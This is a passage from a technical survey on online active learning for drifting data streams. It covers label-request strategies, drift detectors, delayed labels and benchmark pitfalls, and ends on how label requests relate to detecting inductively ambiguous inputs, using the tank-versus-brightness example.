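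For linear classifiers and inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, Hanneke and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. At the start of each batch, it requests every label to find a rough direction for the classifier. It then requests labels only in a band around the current boundary, narrowing the band as the estimate improves. Throughout the batch, it predicts with the final classifier from the previous batch. The numbers of mistakes and label requests are again both of order √(dΔ) T, up to logarithmic factors.

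The constants in this guarantee are too large for it to be useful in practice. In four dimensions, the proof uses about 2.4 billion labels to find the rough direction in the first batch alone. The result still shows how such a method can handle abrupt changes. Each batch affects only a limited number of predictions, so K sudden jumps add at most order K√(d/Δ) mistakes, up to logarithmic factors.

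### Drift with noisy labels

If labels are also noisy, a label that disagrees with the current classifier may be wrong rather than a sign that the rule has changed. In *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (June 2026) presented what they believe is the first efficient algorithm with a useful error guarantee for this case. Halfspaces are linear classifiers. Under Massart noise, each label is flipped with a probability that can depend on the input but never exceeds η < 1/2. Their drift rate Δ limits how much the joint distribution of inputs and labels can change, so it covers input drift, concept drift and changes in the noise.

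The learner receives every label, so this result doesn't save any. It divides the stream into epochs, uses the first half of each to update a linear classifier, and uses the second half to choose the best version from those updates. If every input is at least a distance γ from the true boundary, then in any late enough round, with probability at least 9/10,

error ≤ η + O(Δ^(1/3)/γ),

up to logarithmic factors.

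The power 1/3 comes from another choice of history length. With n labels, the algorithm's estimation error is of order 1/(γ√n), and drift adds error of order Δn/γ. These two terms are equal when n is Δ^(−2/3), and each is then of order Δ^(1/3)/γ. If Δ is one in a million, n is 10,000 rounds and Δ^(1/3) is 1%.

With unlimited computing time, the excess error over the best classifier could be of order √Δ/γ, where √Δ is 0.1% in this example. Ma and colleagues give evidence that no efficient algorithm can achieve this. They prove that tests based on low-degree polynomials, which represent many known efficient methods, can't detect a certain kind of drift soon enough. The same obstacle applies to an active learner, because it has less information than a learner that sees every label.

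### Why the learner can't stop requesting labels

After a restart, the learner requests labels in regions where it was previously certain. It can also get labels there by requesting them for a small fraction of all inputs, chosen at random. *Active Learning with Evolving Streaming Data* (Zliobaite, 2011) warns that without such labels, a learner that concentrates on inputs near its decision boundary will miss changes elsewhere.

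Suppose all labels flip in a region far from the current boundary, and a random input falls in this region with probability s. The learner's usual rule requests no labels there, but it also requests the label of each input with probability p, like the label-efficient forecaster. In each round, it detects the change with probability ps. Therefore

expected rounds until detection = 1/(ps),

expected mistakes until detection = s × 1/(ps) = 1/p.

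The average number of mistakes the learner makes before detecting a change does not depend on the size of the region affected. If it requests labels with probability p = 0.01, it needs 1,000 rounds on average to detect a change that affects 10% of inputs and 100,000 rounds for one that affects 0.1%. It makes an average of 100 mistakes in both cases, because inputs from the smaller region arrive less often.

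If J such changes occur over T rounds, the random checks lead to at most J/p mistakes and pT labels in expectation. If a mistake costs as much as a label, the total is smallest when

p = √(J/T),

which makes both numbers equal to √(JT). For T = 100,000 and J = 10, the learner should check 1% of inputs, and it then makes about 1,000 mistakes and requests about 1,000 labels. Checking only 0.1% would reduce the labels to 100 but raise the limit on mistakes to 10,000.

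The learner usually doesn't know J, but a rough guess is enough. If it plans for 10 changes and 40 occur, it makes up to 4,000 mistakes and requests 1,000 labels. The best p for 40 changes would give 2,000 of each, so the total is only 25% higher than necessary.

Choosing the checks more cleverly doesn't help much. Suppose the inputs fall into 1/s equally likely regions, and the labels in one randomly chosen region flip. The learner can't tell from past labels which region it is. Finding it takes 1/s labels on average with random checks, and still about half as many if the learner checks the regions one by one. If the learner stops checking, any later change can go unnoticed for the rest of the stream.

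The calculation assumes that a single label reveals the whole change. With noisy labels, the learner may need several checks in the same region before it can rule out chance. If it needs five, both optimal numbers grow by a factor of √5, to about 2,240. If it must also locate the region's boundaries, it needs more labels.

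## Query strategies tested on drifting data streams

Random label requests limit the errors caused by an unnoticed change, but they use many labels on inputs that the learner already classifies correctly. Most strategies for drifting streams therefore favour inputs on which the classifier is uncertain. These strategies lack the mistake bounds of the earlier sections, so the evidence for them comes from experiments, many on artificial streams.

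### Five ways to spend a label budget

The budget B is the share of inputs whose labels the learner may request. *Dynamic budget allocation for sparsely labeled drifting data streams* (Aguiar and Cano, 2024) describes a common framework. When an input arrives, the learner first checks whether it has requested labels for no more than a share B of the stream so far. If so, its strategy decides whether to request this input's label.

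The random strategy chooses by chance which labels to request, like the random checks in the previous section, so it eventually detects every kind of change but can be slow to detect a rare one.

With a fixed threshold, the learner requests a label when its confidence, the highest probability it gives to any label, is below a set value such as 0.8. It does not detect changes among inputs that it classifies with confidence above this threshold. If its confidence rises above the threshold for every input, it stops requesting labels.

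With a variable threshold, the learner multiplies the threshold by 1 − s after each request and by 1 + s after each input it examines and skips. For a small s such as 0.01, the two steps nearly cancel, so the threshold settles where about half of the examined inputs trigger a request. With a budget of B = 10%, the learner examines about two inputs in every ten and requests one label, while the budget check makes it skip the other eight without examining them. It therefore has only a mild preference for uncertain inputs, but it can still miss a change among the inputs on which it is most confident.

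The randomized version multiplies the threshold by a random number with mean 1 for each input. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the random number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The learner then requests a label for 3% of inputs with a confidence of 0.95 and 0.6% of inputs with a confidence of 1. Every input therefore has some chance of a label request, though the chance is lowest where the learner is most confident.

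*Active learning with drifting streaming data* (Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues, 2014) also proposed the split strategy, which randomly assigns each input to one of two parts of the stream. In one part the learner requests labels at random, and in the other it uses the variable threshold. The learner trains on all the labels, but its drift detector uses only the randomly requested ones, because they are representative of the stream.

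If B = 10% and a fifth of the inputs go to the random part, the random requests cover 2% of the stream. By the calculation in the previous section, a change that the threshold misses then causes 50 mistakes on average before a random request finds it. With B = 1%, it causes 500. If all requests were random, the averages would be 10 mistakes with B = 10% and 100 with B = 1%. Zliobaite reported in 2011 that strategies of this kind react well to unexpected changes anywhere among the inputs. The Python library scikit-activeml implements the split strategy.

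### A comparison on artificial streams

Aguiar and Cano compared most of these strategies on streams of 100,000 inputs from seven generators, with one, two or three drifts that were either sudden or gradual. The learner predicted each label before it could train on that label. The table gives the average accuracy of a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as labels arrive, on streams with one sudden drift. Selective sampling requests labels at random, with a probability that depends on uncertainty, as the margin-based Perceptron does. PRopagate and DBAL request more labels after they detect a drift.

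| Strategy | 1% budget | 10% budget | 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.8% | 74.9% | 77.4% |
| Fixed threshold | 49.0% | 49.0% | 54.0% |
| Variable threshold | 68.5% | 78.1% | 77.4% |
| Randomized threshold | 64.7% | 75.2% | 80.1% |
| Selective sampling | 69.3% | 80.3% | 77.9% |
| PRopagate | 69.6% | 78.5% | 79.3% |
| DBAL | 75.2% | 82.8% | 84.0% |

The variable threshold beat random requests by about three points at the two smaller budgets but did not beat them at the largest. Selective sampling was less accurate with a 20% budget than with a 10% budget, so differences of two or three points in this table may be due to chance. With a fixed threshold and a budget of 1% or 10%, the classifier gave almost every input the same label. The study lists the same share of labels for this strategy as for the others, so too few requests can't fully explain the result.

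The results also depend on the classifier. On streams with gradual drift and a budget of 20%, random requests were the best of the seven strategies for three of the five classifiers. With one of these, an adaptive random forest, they reached 83.4%, compared with 83.0% for the variable threshold. At a budget of 1%, the variable threshold did better, reaching 68.9% compared with 66.2% for random requests. Choosing uncertain inputs seems to help most when labels are scarce.

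The comparison doesn't include the split strategy, so it can't show whether setting aside some of the budget for random labels improves accuracy.

### Drift detectors as request triggers

After a sudden change, a learner needs many new labels quickly. *Active learning for data streams* (Cacciarelli and Kulahci, 2023) describes a general procedure in which the learner passes the result of each request to a drift detector. If the detector gives a warning, the learner starts training a second classifier and requests labels at a higher rate. If the detector then confirms the drift, the learner replaces the old classifier with the new one and raises the rate further. A common detector is ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent errors and checks whether the average differs between the newer and older parts.

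PRopagate, by Castellani and colleagues, keeps the overall budget fixed, so if it requests extra labels after a drift, it has to request fewer later. Suppose the normal rate is 10% and the learner requests 30% of labels for 1,000 rounds after a drift. If it then drops to 5%, it needs 4,000 rounds to return to the average, and if a second drift occurs in that period, it will be requesting labels at half its usual rate. In Aguiar and Cano's experiments with the Hoeffding tree and a 10% budget, PRopagate's accuracy fell from 78.5% with one sudden drift to 67.5% with three, the largest fall of any strategy. One would expect such a fall from this weakness, although the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

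Aguiar and Cano's DBAL has a lower budget for normal periods and an upper budget of 20% for the 100 labels after a drift. A warning raises the budget to half the upper one, and DBAL doesn't save labels later. In the table's 10% column, the lower budget was 5%, and DBAL used 8.3% of the labels, fewer than the strategies it beat. In the 20% column, it used 15.8%, but with three sudden drifts it used 24.4%, so part of its advantage at that budget came from additional labels.

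A low label rate also delays the detector. If it needs 50 labels from the new period, collecting them takes about 500 rounds at a rate of 10% and 5,000 at 1%. With its lower budget set to 1%, DBAL detected some drifts late, missed others, and gave many false warnings in stable periods. Averaged over all the streams with sudden drift, raising the lower budget to 5% increased the Hoeffding tree's accuracy from 68.9% to 79.4% and the share of labels requested from 1.4% to 9.3%. Raising it further to 10% added only 2.3 points of accuracy and increased the share of labels to 19.8%.

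A more basic problem is that DBAL's detector receives errors only from inputs that the uncertainty rule selects. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of the inputs it is confident about, which make up 90% of the stream, and on 40% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 5.8%. If a drift raises the error rate on confident inputs to 30%, the overall rate rises to 31%. But if the learner requests labels only for uncertain inputs, the detector measures an error rate of 40% both before and after the drift. ADWIN's mathematical guarantees cover changes in the numbers it receives, so they don't help if those numbers aren't representative of the stream. The split strategy avoids this problem, though its detector receives only a fraction of the labels.

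### Drift signals without labels

Detecting drift without labels would avoid both the delay and the bias, but Cacciarelli and Kulahci point out that unlabelled inputs can't reveal a change that affects only the labels. Many real drifts also change the inputs, though, and some researchers have tried to detect harmful drifts from disagreement within an ensemble, a group of classifiers that vote.

Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) tested one version of this idea in *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*.

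1. It splits the latest inputs into two consecutive windows.
2. It labels the inputs with the ensemble's own predictions and then flips those labels.
3. It trains one copy of the ensemble on each window's flipped labels.
4. It measures how often each pair of classifiers within a copy disagrees.
5. It reports a drift if a statistical test finds that the two copies have different patterns of disagreement.

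The reasoning is that the flipped labels should have more effect where the ensemble has learned little. For a fixed ensemble, though, the calculation depends only on the inputs, so a change in the labels alone can't affect it until new true labels have changed the ensemble.

Neves and colleagues tested ensembles of 100 classifiers on artificial streams of 90,000 inputs with five drifts each. On a stream with sudden rotations of the boundary, neural networks took 365 inputs on average to detect a drift and gave one false alarm, while incremental decision trees took 2,025 inputs. On another stream, the neural networks took 490 inputs and gave no false alarms, while the trees took 2,000 and gave 18. Neves and colleagues attribute the difference to the way a tree adapts, which is mainly by adding branches and rarely by revising old ones, so a few flipped labels may hardly affect its predictions.

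The experiment also included detectors that monitor the classifier's errors. One of these, HDDM_A, needed only 71 inputs on the first stream and 61 on the second, but it received the label of every input. If it received a random 1% of the labels and needed the same number of labels, it would take about 7,100 and 6,100 rounds. Disagreement among neural networks could therefore still be useful when labels are scarce, but this experiment didn't test any detector with a label budget.

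### Deep networks

VeSSAL, the batch algorithm in *Streaming Active Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, represents an input by the gradient that would update the network's last layer if its predicted label were correct. VeSSAL is more likely to request a label if this gradient points in a direction that the inputs already selected for the batch don't cover, much as in QuFUR.

VeSSAL then scales the probability so that requests match a target rate. If the target is 10% and an input is three times as unusual as the average so far, the learner requests its label with probability 30%. This makes the budget easy to control, but the learner keeps requesting about 10% of labels even when the whole stream is familiar, because the probability depends on how unusual an input is compared with others. BBQ, by contrast, stops requesting labels in directions it has already learned.

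Test-time adaptation updates a trained network during use, usually without labels. *Active Test-Time Adaptation* (Gui, Li and Ji, 2024) lets the learner request labels for some inputs, up to a limit for the whole test period. Inputs arrive in batches whose distribution keeps changing, so the learner has to decide both which inputs to have labelled and how many labels to save for later batches.

The learner in *WISE-ATTA* (2026) works with far fewer labels. It may request one label per batch, in only a share r of the batches. With r = 10% and batches of 100 inputs, that is one label per 1,000 inputs. A pacing rule selects the batches, and a separate rule based on drift selects the input within each. At this rate, random checks would need an average of 10,000 inputs to find a change that affects 10% of them, so the learner has to get most of its information about drift from unlabelled data.

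A learner with few labels can also create additional training examples from each one. *SiameseDuo++* (2025) combines this with siamese networks, which learn by comparing pairs of inputs. One experiment uses an artificial stream with a sudden drift at step 3,000 and budgets of 25%, 10% and 1%. At 1%, the learner has about 30 labels when the drift occurs and receives about 50 more by step 8,000, when the experiment first compares the methods. The paper reports that its method is significantly less sensitive to the budget than the others tested. That result covers a single drift in an artificial stream, so it provides little evidence about high-dimensional data or repeated changes.

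For all of these methods, the important baseline is the same network, trained in the same way on the same number of randomly chosen labels. Comparing with unlabelled adaptation shows only that labels help, and comparing with a different network mixes the effect of the request rule with that of the training method.

### Labels that arrive late

The strategies so far assume that the learner receives labels immediately, but a human expert or a laboratory test may take days to provide one. Meanwhile, the learner may keep requesting labels for similar inputs because it hasn't yet learned from the first. Suppose labels arrive 500 rounds late and 5% of the inputs come from a new group. A learner that requests a label for every input in this group will make about 25 requests before the first label arrives.

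Cacciarelli and Kulahci describe two methods that can avoid redundant requests when labels arrive late. Castellani and colleagues estimate each missing label from the labels of nearby inputs, so a pending request already makes the learner less uncertain about its neighbours. Pham and colleagues simulate the pending labels, average over several simulations, and ignore old labels that will have dropped out of the training window by the time the new one arrives. Both methods' estimates depend on old labels, which may be wrong after a drift.

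Late labels also slow the response to a drift. *DT-GOL* (Wang and You, 2026) studies streams in which every label arrives a fixed number of steps late. If the delay is 500 steps and the rule changes at step 5,000, all the labels that arrive before step 5,500 follow the old rule. Until then, the learner trains on these labels while predicting inputs that follow the new rule. *DT-GOL* trains one classifier only on true labels and another on estimated labels for the most recent inputs. It doesn't request labels, since every label eventually arrives. An active learner must also decide which labels to request during the delay, when its classifier is out of date.

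*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes Drift2Act, a system that uses unlabelled signals to estimate whether the inputs, the labelling rule or only a subgroup has changed. It then requests labels for a random sample of recent inputs and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is below a chosen limit, the system keeps predicting and makes only minor corrections, such as recalibration. Otherwise it stops predicting, hands cases to a person, and may retrain the model or restore an earlier version. Drift2Act limits how many labels it requests and sets a minimum waiting time between major interventions.

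The error bound has a proof, unlike the gains of the query strategies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error over the recent window stays within the bound throughout the stream. The proof assumes that the learner chooses inputs to label uniformly at random from the window, or from fixed groups within it, even though labelling random inputs looks wasteful for training. The theorem does not apply if the learner chooses uncertain inputs instead.

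The guarantee requires many labels. If a sample of 100 labels contains five errors, a standard bound for a single point in time, with δ = 0.05, still allows a true error rate of up to 17%. To show that the rate is below 10%, the learner would need about 600 labels with the same share of errors, and more if the bound must hold at all times.

Delay weakens the guarantee further. If the window covers the last 1,000 rounds and labels take 500 rounds to arrive, only the older half of the window can have labels. The system can wait for the rest, but then the bound applies to a period that has already passed. Lamaakal and colleagues allow for a short, fixed delay. On two image datasets and an artificial stream, they report almost no violations of the error limit and fast recovery. These results are experimental, and the theorem doesn't cover recovery speed or the burden of the system's interventions.

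### Weaknesses in the experiments

The review *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) calls the lack of a random baseline a critical flaw, because query strategies can do no better than random selection, or even worse, when the distribution shifts. It cites a comparison of seven strategies for labelling long environmental recordings, in which margin sampling never beat random selection. It also describes the speedup factor, the number of labels a strategy needs divided by the number random selection needs. This measure assumes that both eventually reach the same performance. Performance on a drifting stream may never settle, so accuracy over the whole stream is a better basis for comparison.

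Many experiments also use information that a deployed learner wouldn't have. Aguiar and Cano tuned DBAL's upper budget and window size on the same generators they used for the comparison. This probably didn't matter much, since accuracy hardly changed with these settings. The lower budget mattered a great deal, and its best value depends on how often the stream drifts. Neves and colleagues tuned their detectors with a score that depends on the true drift times. This should have helped the tree ensembles too, so their poor results are more convincing than an equally large success would have been.

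Autocorrelated labels, where each label tends to repeat the one before, can make a strategy look better than it is. Suppose two labels are equally common and each has a 90% chance of being the same as the last. A learner that sees every label and always predicts the previous one is right 90% of the time without looking at the inputs. If it instead requests 10% of labels at random and predicts the latest one it has seen, it is right about 64% of the time. An accuracy of 64% on such a stream is no evidence that a learner has learned anything about the inputs, so a fair test should include this baseline with the same label budget and delay.

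## Whether label requests identify ambiguous inputs

Accuracy measures whether the requested labels were useful, but not why the learner requested them. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted a classifier that detects when its training data don't determine the label of a new input, and asks a person only then. They called this problem inductive ambiguity identification. For use in safety-critical systems, they hoped for guarantees as strong as "no significant mistakes after a certain period".

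Active learning looked relevant to them, but most of it assumed either a very simple hypothesis class or i.i.d. data. In a footnote, they acknowledged that some online active learning relaxes the i.i.d. assumption, but said, without giving a reason, that they did not see how to apply it to their problem. The work they cited is by Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan, who introduced Selective Sampler, so we can check what that algorithm and its relatives would do.

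The main example is an old parable about an army that trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well because all the Soviet tanks were photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so it has learned to measure brightness. The story may never have happened, but the computer scientist Tom Dietterich described a similar case in his own laboratory. A classifier there learned to recognize types of bugs on microscope slides from the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day each type was prepared.

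### Three reasons to request a label

A learner may request a label because past data don't determine it, because the label is noisy, or because the input is unfamiliar. These conditions often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

Suppose a learner of noiseless thresholds knows that 0.4999 has label 0 and 0.5001 has label 1. The input 0.5 is fairly familiar because it is very close to both, but the learner can't yet determine its label. The input 0.99 may be far from everything the learner has seen, but its label must be 1. With noisy labels, if a learner has found from thousands of labels that an input gets label 1 half the time, it can't predict the next label even though it has nothing left to learn about the rule.

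Some proposals for detecting ambiguity detect unfamiliarity instead. *Ambiguity Detection* suggests penalizing a classifier for the share of the input space that it assigns to known classes, so that it answers "unknown" everywhere else. Such a classifier would decline to label 0.99 in the threshold example. (The post also criticizes KWIK for assuming i.i.d. data, but KWIK lets an adversary choose every input.) *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related confusion in methods for recognizing inputs from a new distribution. Some treat high uncertainty as a sign of a new distribution, and others use distance from the training data.

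### The tank example in a linear model

Let tank type be +1 for Soviet and −1 for American, and let brightness be +1 for sunny and −1 for cloudy. Each image is the vector

x = (type, brightness)/√2,

which has length 1. The learner starts with 100 labelled images in which the two features always match, and +1 is the label for Soviet tanks.

Under the noisy linear rule, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit these labels equally well. Both give a sunny Soviet tank an expected label of 0.71. But for a sunny American tank, (1, 0) gives −0.71 and (0, 1) gives +0.71, so the data don't determine which label is more likely.

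All the labelled images lie along a single direction, and the sunny American tank is perpendicular to it. BBQ's statistic r is 1/102 for another matching image and 1/2 for the sunny American tank. With κ = 1/2, BBQ requests a label in round 101 if r is above about 0.1, so it would request the tank's label and skip the matching image's. If only mismatched images followed, BBQ would request the first nine labels and skip the tenth. Cloudy Soviet tanks count towards the nine because they lie on the same line as sunny American tanks, in the opposite direction.

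Now suppose the learner's only feature is brightness. The sunny American tank and the sunny Soviet tank are then the same input, with r = 1/102 for both. BBQ skips the label and predicts "Soviet". No other rule for measuring confidence could do better with this feature, because the two inputs are identical.

Between these extremes, the result depends on how the learner scales the features. If brightness is three times as large as type, r for the sunny American tank falls to 0.27, which still triggers a request. If brightness is 30 times as large, r is 0.014, and BBQ would not request the label before about round 5,000. Because the learner also assumes that the weight vector has length at most 1, this scaling in effect assumes that tank type hardly matters.

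### The request rules on the same test

The margin-based Perceptron does worse than BBQ here. Suppose the labels are noiseless and brightness is three times as large as type. After one mistake on the matching images, the Perceptron's weight vector points along their direction and never changes. Its margin is 1 for a matching image and 0.8 for the sunny American tank. With b = 1/2, it requests a label with probability 33% for the matching image and 38% for the tank. It is therefore only slightly more likely to request a label for the ambiguous image, and if it doesn't, it predicts "Soviet". Confidence thresholds for drifting streams have the same weakness if the classifier's confidence depends only on its margin.

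The rules based on disagreement pass the test if one hypothesis uses type and another uses brightness. These two hypotheses make the same predictions on every matching image, so SAGE can't rule out one without the other, however many matching images it sees. The learner with the weighted potential from the injection model also abstains on the sunny American tank if the clean inputs are all matching images. The two hypotheses never disagree on clean inputs, so the potential stays at 1 whichever label the tank has.

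The table adds a second test, a familiar input whose label is a fair coin flip. An ideal detector of inductive ambiguity would request the label of the sunny American tank and eventually stop requesting labels for the coin-flip input.

| Rule | Sunny American tank, type and brightness both available | Familiar input with a coin-flip label |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coin | Same probability as for any other input | Same probability throughout |
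| Margin-based Perceptron | Depends on the scale of the features | Keeps requesting many labels |
| Disagreement, no perfect expert | Requests if the two kinds of expert have equal weight | Rarely requests if the experts agree, but may never stop if they don't |
| BBQ | Requests | Requests less and less often |
| Selective Sampler and SAGE | Request | Can keep requesting |
| KWIK with noisy labels | Outputs ⊥ | Stops once it knows the probability to within ε |
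| Weighted potential, known clean distribution | Abstains | Not covered, since labels must be noiseless |

An observer learns very little from Selective Sampler's request at this stage. With δ = 0.05, its confidence width exceeds every possible margin even for a matching image, as in the earlier example with two axes, so it requests both labels. It needs about 750 labels for matching images before it starts to skip them.

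If brightness is the only feature, every rule in the table treats the sunny American tank exactly like a sunny Soviet one. The fixed coin still requests some labels for familiar inputs, so it might reveal the error, but the learner can't tell what went wrong. If half of the sunny images show American tanks, the labels of sunny images look random to a learner that sees only brightness. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) makes the general point that the same variation can count as noise or as ignorance, depending on the model class and the features.

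### What a skipped label guarantees

The best argument that label requests indicate ambiguity comes from the rounds in which the learner doesn't request a label. CAL requests a label exactly when the hypotheses that fit the past labels disagree about the input, so when it doesn't request one, they all agree. If the labels are noiseless and the true rule is in the class, CAL therefore requests a label exactly when the input is inductively ambiguous relative to that class, whatever order the inputs arrive in.

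With noisy labels, only one direction of this equivalence holds. If the true model is in the class, Selective Sampler and SAGE predict the more likely label in every round in which they don't request a label, with high probability and even against an adaptive adversary. If the learner also waits for the answer whenever it makes a request, it never acts on a wrong guess about which label is more likely. This is close to the kind of guarantee Taylor and colleagues wanted. But a request no longer shows that the label was open, because the learner may also request labels for familiar inputs with small margins.

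A system could report the confidence width with each label request to help distinguish ambiguous inputs from inputs the learner has not yet estimated precisely, since the request alone does not show the difference. Suppose one request has a margin of 0.01 and a width of 0.02, and another has a margin of 0.3 and a width of 0.5. The first estimate is precise enough to show that the two labels are almost equally likely. The second is so imprecise that either label could still be the more likely one, despite the larger margin.

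### The link to selective classification

A selective classifier may decline to label some inputs. The strictest version uses the same test as KWIK's enumeration algorithm, so it never makes an error in the realizable, noiseless case. El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* connects selective classification with active learning.

To turn the selective classifier into an active learner, one requests a label whenever it would decline to answer. The learner can infer every skipped label, so by round t it knows all t − 1 earlier ones. If a(m) is the probability that a selective classifier trained on m i.i.d. examples declines to answer, then

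expected labels = a(0) + a(1) + … + a(T − 1).

If a(m) falls as 2/m, as it does for thresholds, the learner requests about 2 ln T labels. If a(m) falls only as 1/√m, the learner requests about 2√T labels, or 632 for T = 100,000. A classifier that rarely abstains therefore gives an active learner that needs few labels. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) considers the agnostic case, where even the best hypothesis may make errors.

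The disagreement coefficient, which also appears in SAGE's label bound for i.i.d. inputs, determines how quickly a(m) falls. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) uses a simpler version for classifiers, which compares the maximum error rate of low-error hypotheses to the share of inputs on which they disagree. If the coefficient is 2 and every remaining hypothesis has an error rate of at most 1%, the learner requests labels for at most 2% of inputs.

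This calculation leaves out the inputs that matter in the tank example. If the distribution produces only matching images, the hypotheses "type" and "brightness" never disagree on a random input and add nothing to the coefficient. The strict selective classifier still abstains on the first sunny American tank, so it makes no errors under the new distribution, but the bound on the number of abstentions no longer applies.

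### Ambiguity between ideas

A learner's label requests can only distinguish between hypotheses in its class. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* gives a reason to doubt that reducing label requests is the same problem as noticing an ambiguous concept. It uses the story of a classifier that was meant to detect tanks but learned to detect brightness. Because brightness is simple, a learner would probably discover it first, and might then show the user random pixel patterns of intermediate brightness. The user, not knowing what the learner was testing, would label them all "not tanks". The learner would conclude that only very bright images count as tanks, without ever considering a concept other than brightness.

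The same thing can happen in a stream, where the learner can't construct its own images. Suppose brightness ranges from 0 to 1, with the cloudy training images below 0.3 and the sunny ones above 0.7. A CAL learner whose hypotheses are all thresholds on brightness requests labels only for images between 0.3 and 0.7. It labels a sunny American tank with a brightness of 0.8 "Soviet" without making a request. Each request identifies an image on which the brightness thresholds consistent with the data disagree, but that disagreement has nothing to do with the kind of tank.

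Adding one hypothesis based on tank type would fix this example. The Arbital page describes a harder task, which is to notice that the training data could illustrate more than one plausible idea. One commenter on the page thought a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict how a person would label the unusual images, which would make this a problem of motivation, not inference. The reply was that a system can't rely on this ability while it is still using the same kind of induction to learn what a user is and what the user wants.

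Unlike the learner in this story, an online learner only asks about inputs that have arrived and need an answer. This is an advantage because an active learner that is free to choose its questions may ask weird, uninformative ones, as Arbital's *Reliable prediction* warns. But an online learner can't ask about a sunny American tank until one arrives in the stream.

### Classes that are too narrow or too rich

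All the guarantees fail if the true rule is outside the class, as in the earlier example of a linear learner that confidently mislabels a diagonal it has never seen. Taylor and colleagues raised the same objection to KWIK, and also criticized its restriction to simple hypothesis classes. They wanted a learner that detects patterns none of its hypotheses can model. Agnostic KWIK learning partly addresses this, but they point out that it can require exponentially many labels in the dimension, even for a linear class.

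Switching to a richer class to remedy this can make almost every input ambiguous. Suppose images have 20 binary features, and all 20 are equal to each other in every training image. If the label is an exact linear function of the features, a KWIK learner outputs ⊥ at most 20 times. If the label can be any function of the features, the training data determine it for only two of the 1,048,576 possible combinations, and the learner has to request a label the first time it meets each of the others. Each request is justified, because the class contains functions that fit all the labels so far but give the new input different labels, though a person would find nearly all of these requests pointless.

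Taylor and colleagues hoped that Bayesian learners might avoid this by giving different hypotheses different weights. A Bayesian learner with a variable for how much light levels matter automatically becomes uncertain about images whose label depends on that variable. They added that choosing the right variables is difficult in practice.

Another option is conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels that contains the true one, say, 95% of the time. A set with more than one label suggests that the input is ambiguous. But over 100,000 rounds, a 95% rate allows 5,000 sets that omit the true label, and even this rate is guaranteed only if the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A stream that suddenly includes photos of American tanks in sunshine violates this condition.

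### A grain of truth

In a 2016 talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor proposed weakening the assumption that the truth lies in the class. The learner has a prior Q over labelling functions, and some unknown prior P is the right one. The grain-of-truth assumption is that, for some k and every function f,

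Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k.

The learner must therefore treat anything that is likely under P as at least somewhat likely. The aim is to do almost as well, on average over P, as a learner that knows P.

The inequality immediately limits the damage from a poor prior. Let M(f) be the expected number of mistakes when f is the true function. Then

Σ P(f)M(f) ≤ k Σ Q(f)M(f),

so the learner makes at most k times as many mistakes on average as it expects to make under its own prior. Suppose the inputs are fixed in advance, k = 100 and T = 100,000. To keep the average number of mistakes under P to at most one, the learner can skip a label whenever it thinks its probability of being wrong is at most one in ten million.

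In the tank example, a learner might give brightness a prior probability of 99% and type 1%. If type is the right rule, the assumption holds with k = 100. When the sunny American tank arrives, the learner's estimated chance of being wrong is 1%, far above one in ten million, so it requests the label. If labels are noiseless, this one label is enough to identify the right rule.

The same threshold can also trigger many unnecessary requests. Each one might rule out only a ten-millionth of the remaining probability, so the bound from this argument would be more than 40 million requests, which is no limit on a stream of 100,000 rounds. The assumption also doesn't help a learner that sees only brightness, because such a learner gives zero probability to every rule that depends on type, and no finite k satisfies the inequality.

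Taylor described the work as unfinished. Initial results suggested that a learner could do well and avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some cases, including online supervised learning.

### Confident errors in trained classifiers

Neural networks can represent both tank type and brightness, so in principle they belong to the favourable case. In practice, their uncertainty scores may or may not rise when a new input separates two features that used to occur together.

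Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, studied the problem in a setting with two features, only one of which determines the label. When the features were strongly correlated in the training data, a maximum-margin classifier learned a tilted boundary and was confidently wrong in a large region. A learner that requests labels for points close to this boundary skips that region and queries uncertain points that the classifier already gets right. A Bayesian logistic regression model had the same problem. Both models are linear, so the failure doesn't require a complicated network.

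One remedy uses metadata, such as the country where a photograph was taken. The learner averages its uncertainty over all the images from each source and requests labels for images from the sources with the highest averages. This reportedly improves accuracy on the subgroups where classifiers do worst. The method helps only if sources differ in how often features occur together, because otherwise the averages don't show which sources to choose.

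A more direct approach is to make the learner search for a second explanation. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee, Yao and Finn trained a network with several outputs, or heads. Each head had to fit the training labels, while the heads' predictions on unlabelled images from the new distribution had to be as close as possible to statistically independent. Rewarding disagreement alone could produce a head that reverses another's answers while using the same feature. The learner then requested labels for the images on which the heads disagreed most and kept the most accurate head. An ordinary ensemble doesn't find a second explanation, because its members all tend to settle on the same simple feature.

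In experiments where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly during training, this method did better with 4 labels from the new distribution than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. It comes closer than any of the standard request rules to detecting that a second hypothesis also fits the labels. But it needs unlabelled images from the new distribution in advance, because it uses them to make its heads disagree. An online learner that has never received an image of an American tank in sunshine can't do this.

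When a learner has several explanations, *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) suggests a greedy method, which requests the label that eliminates the most wrong ones. It estimates that random selection needs 100 times as many labels when the explanations disagree on only 1% of examples as when they disagree on all of them. This estimate is empirical, and the greedy method has no worst-case guarantee.

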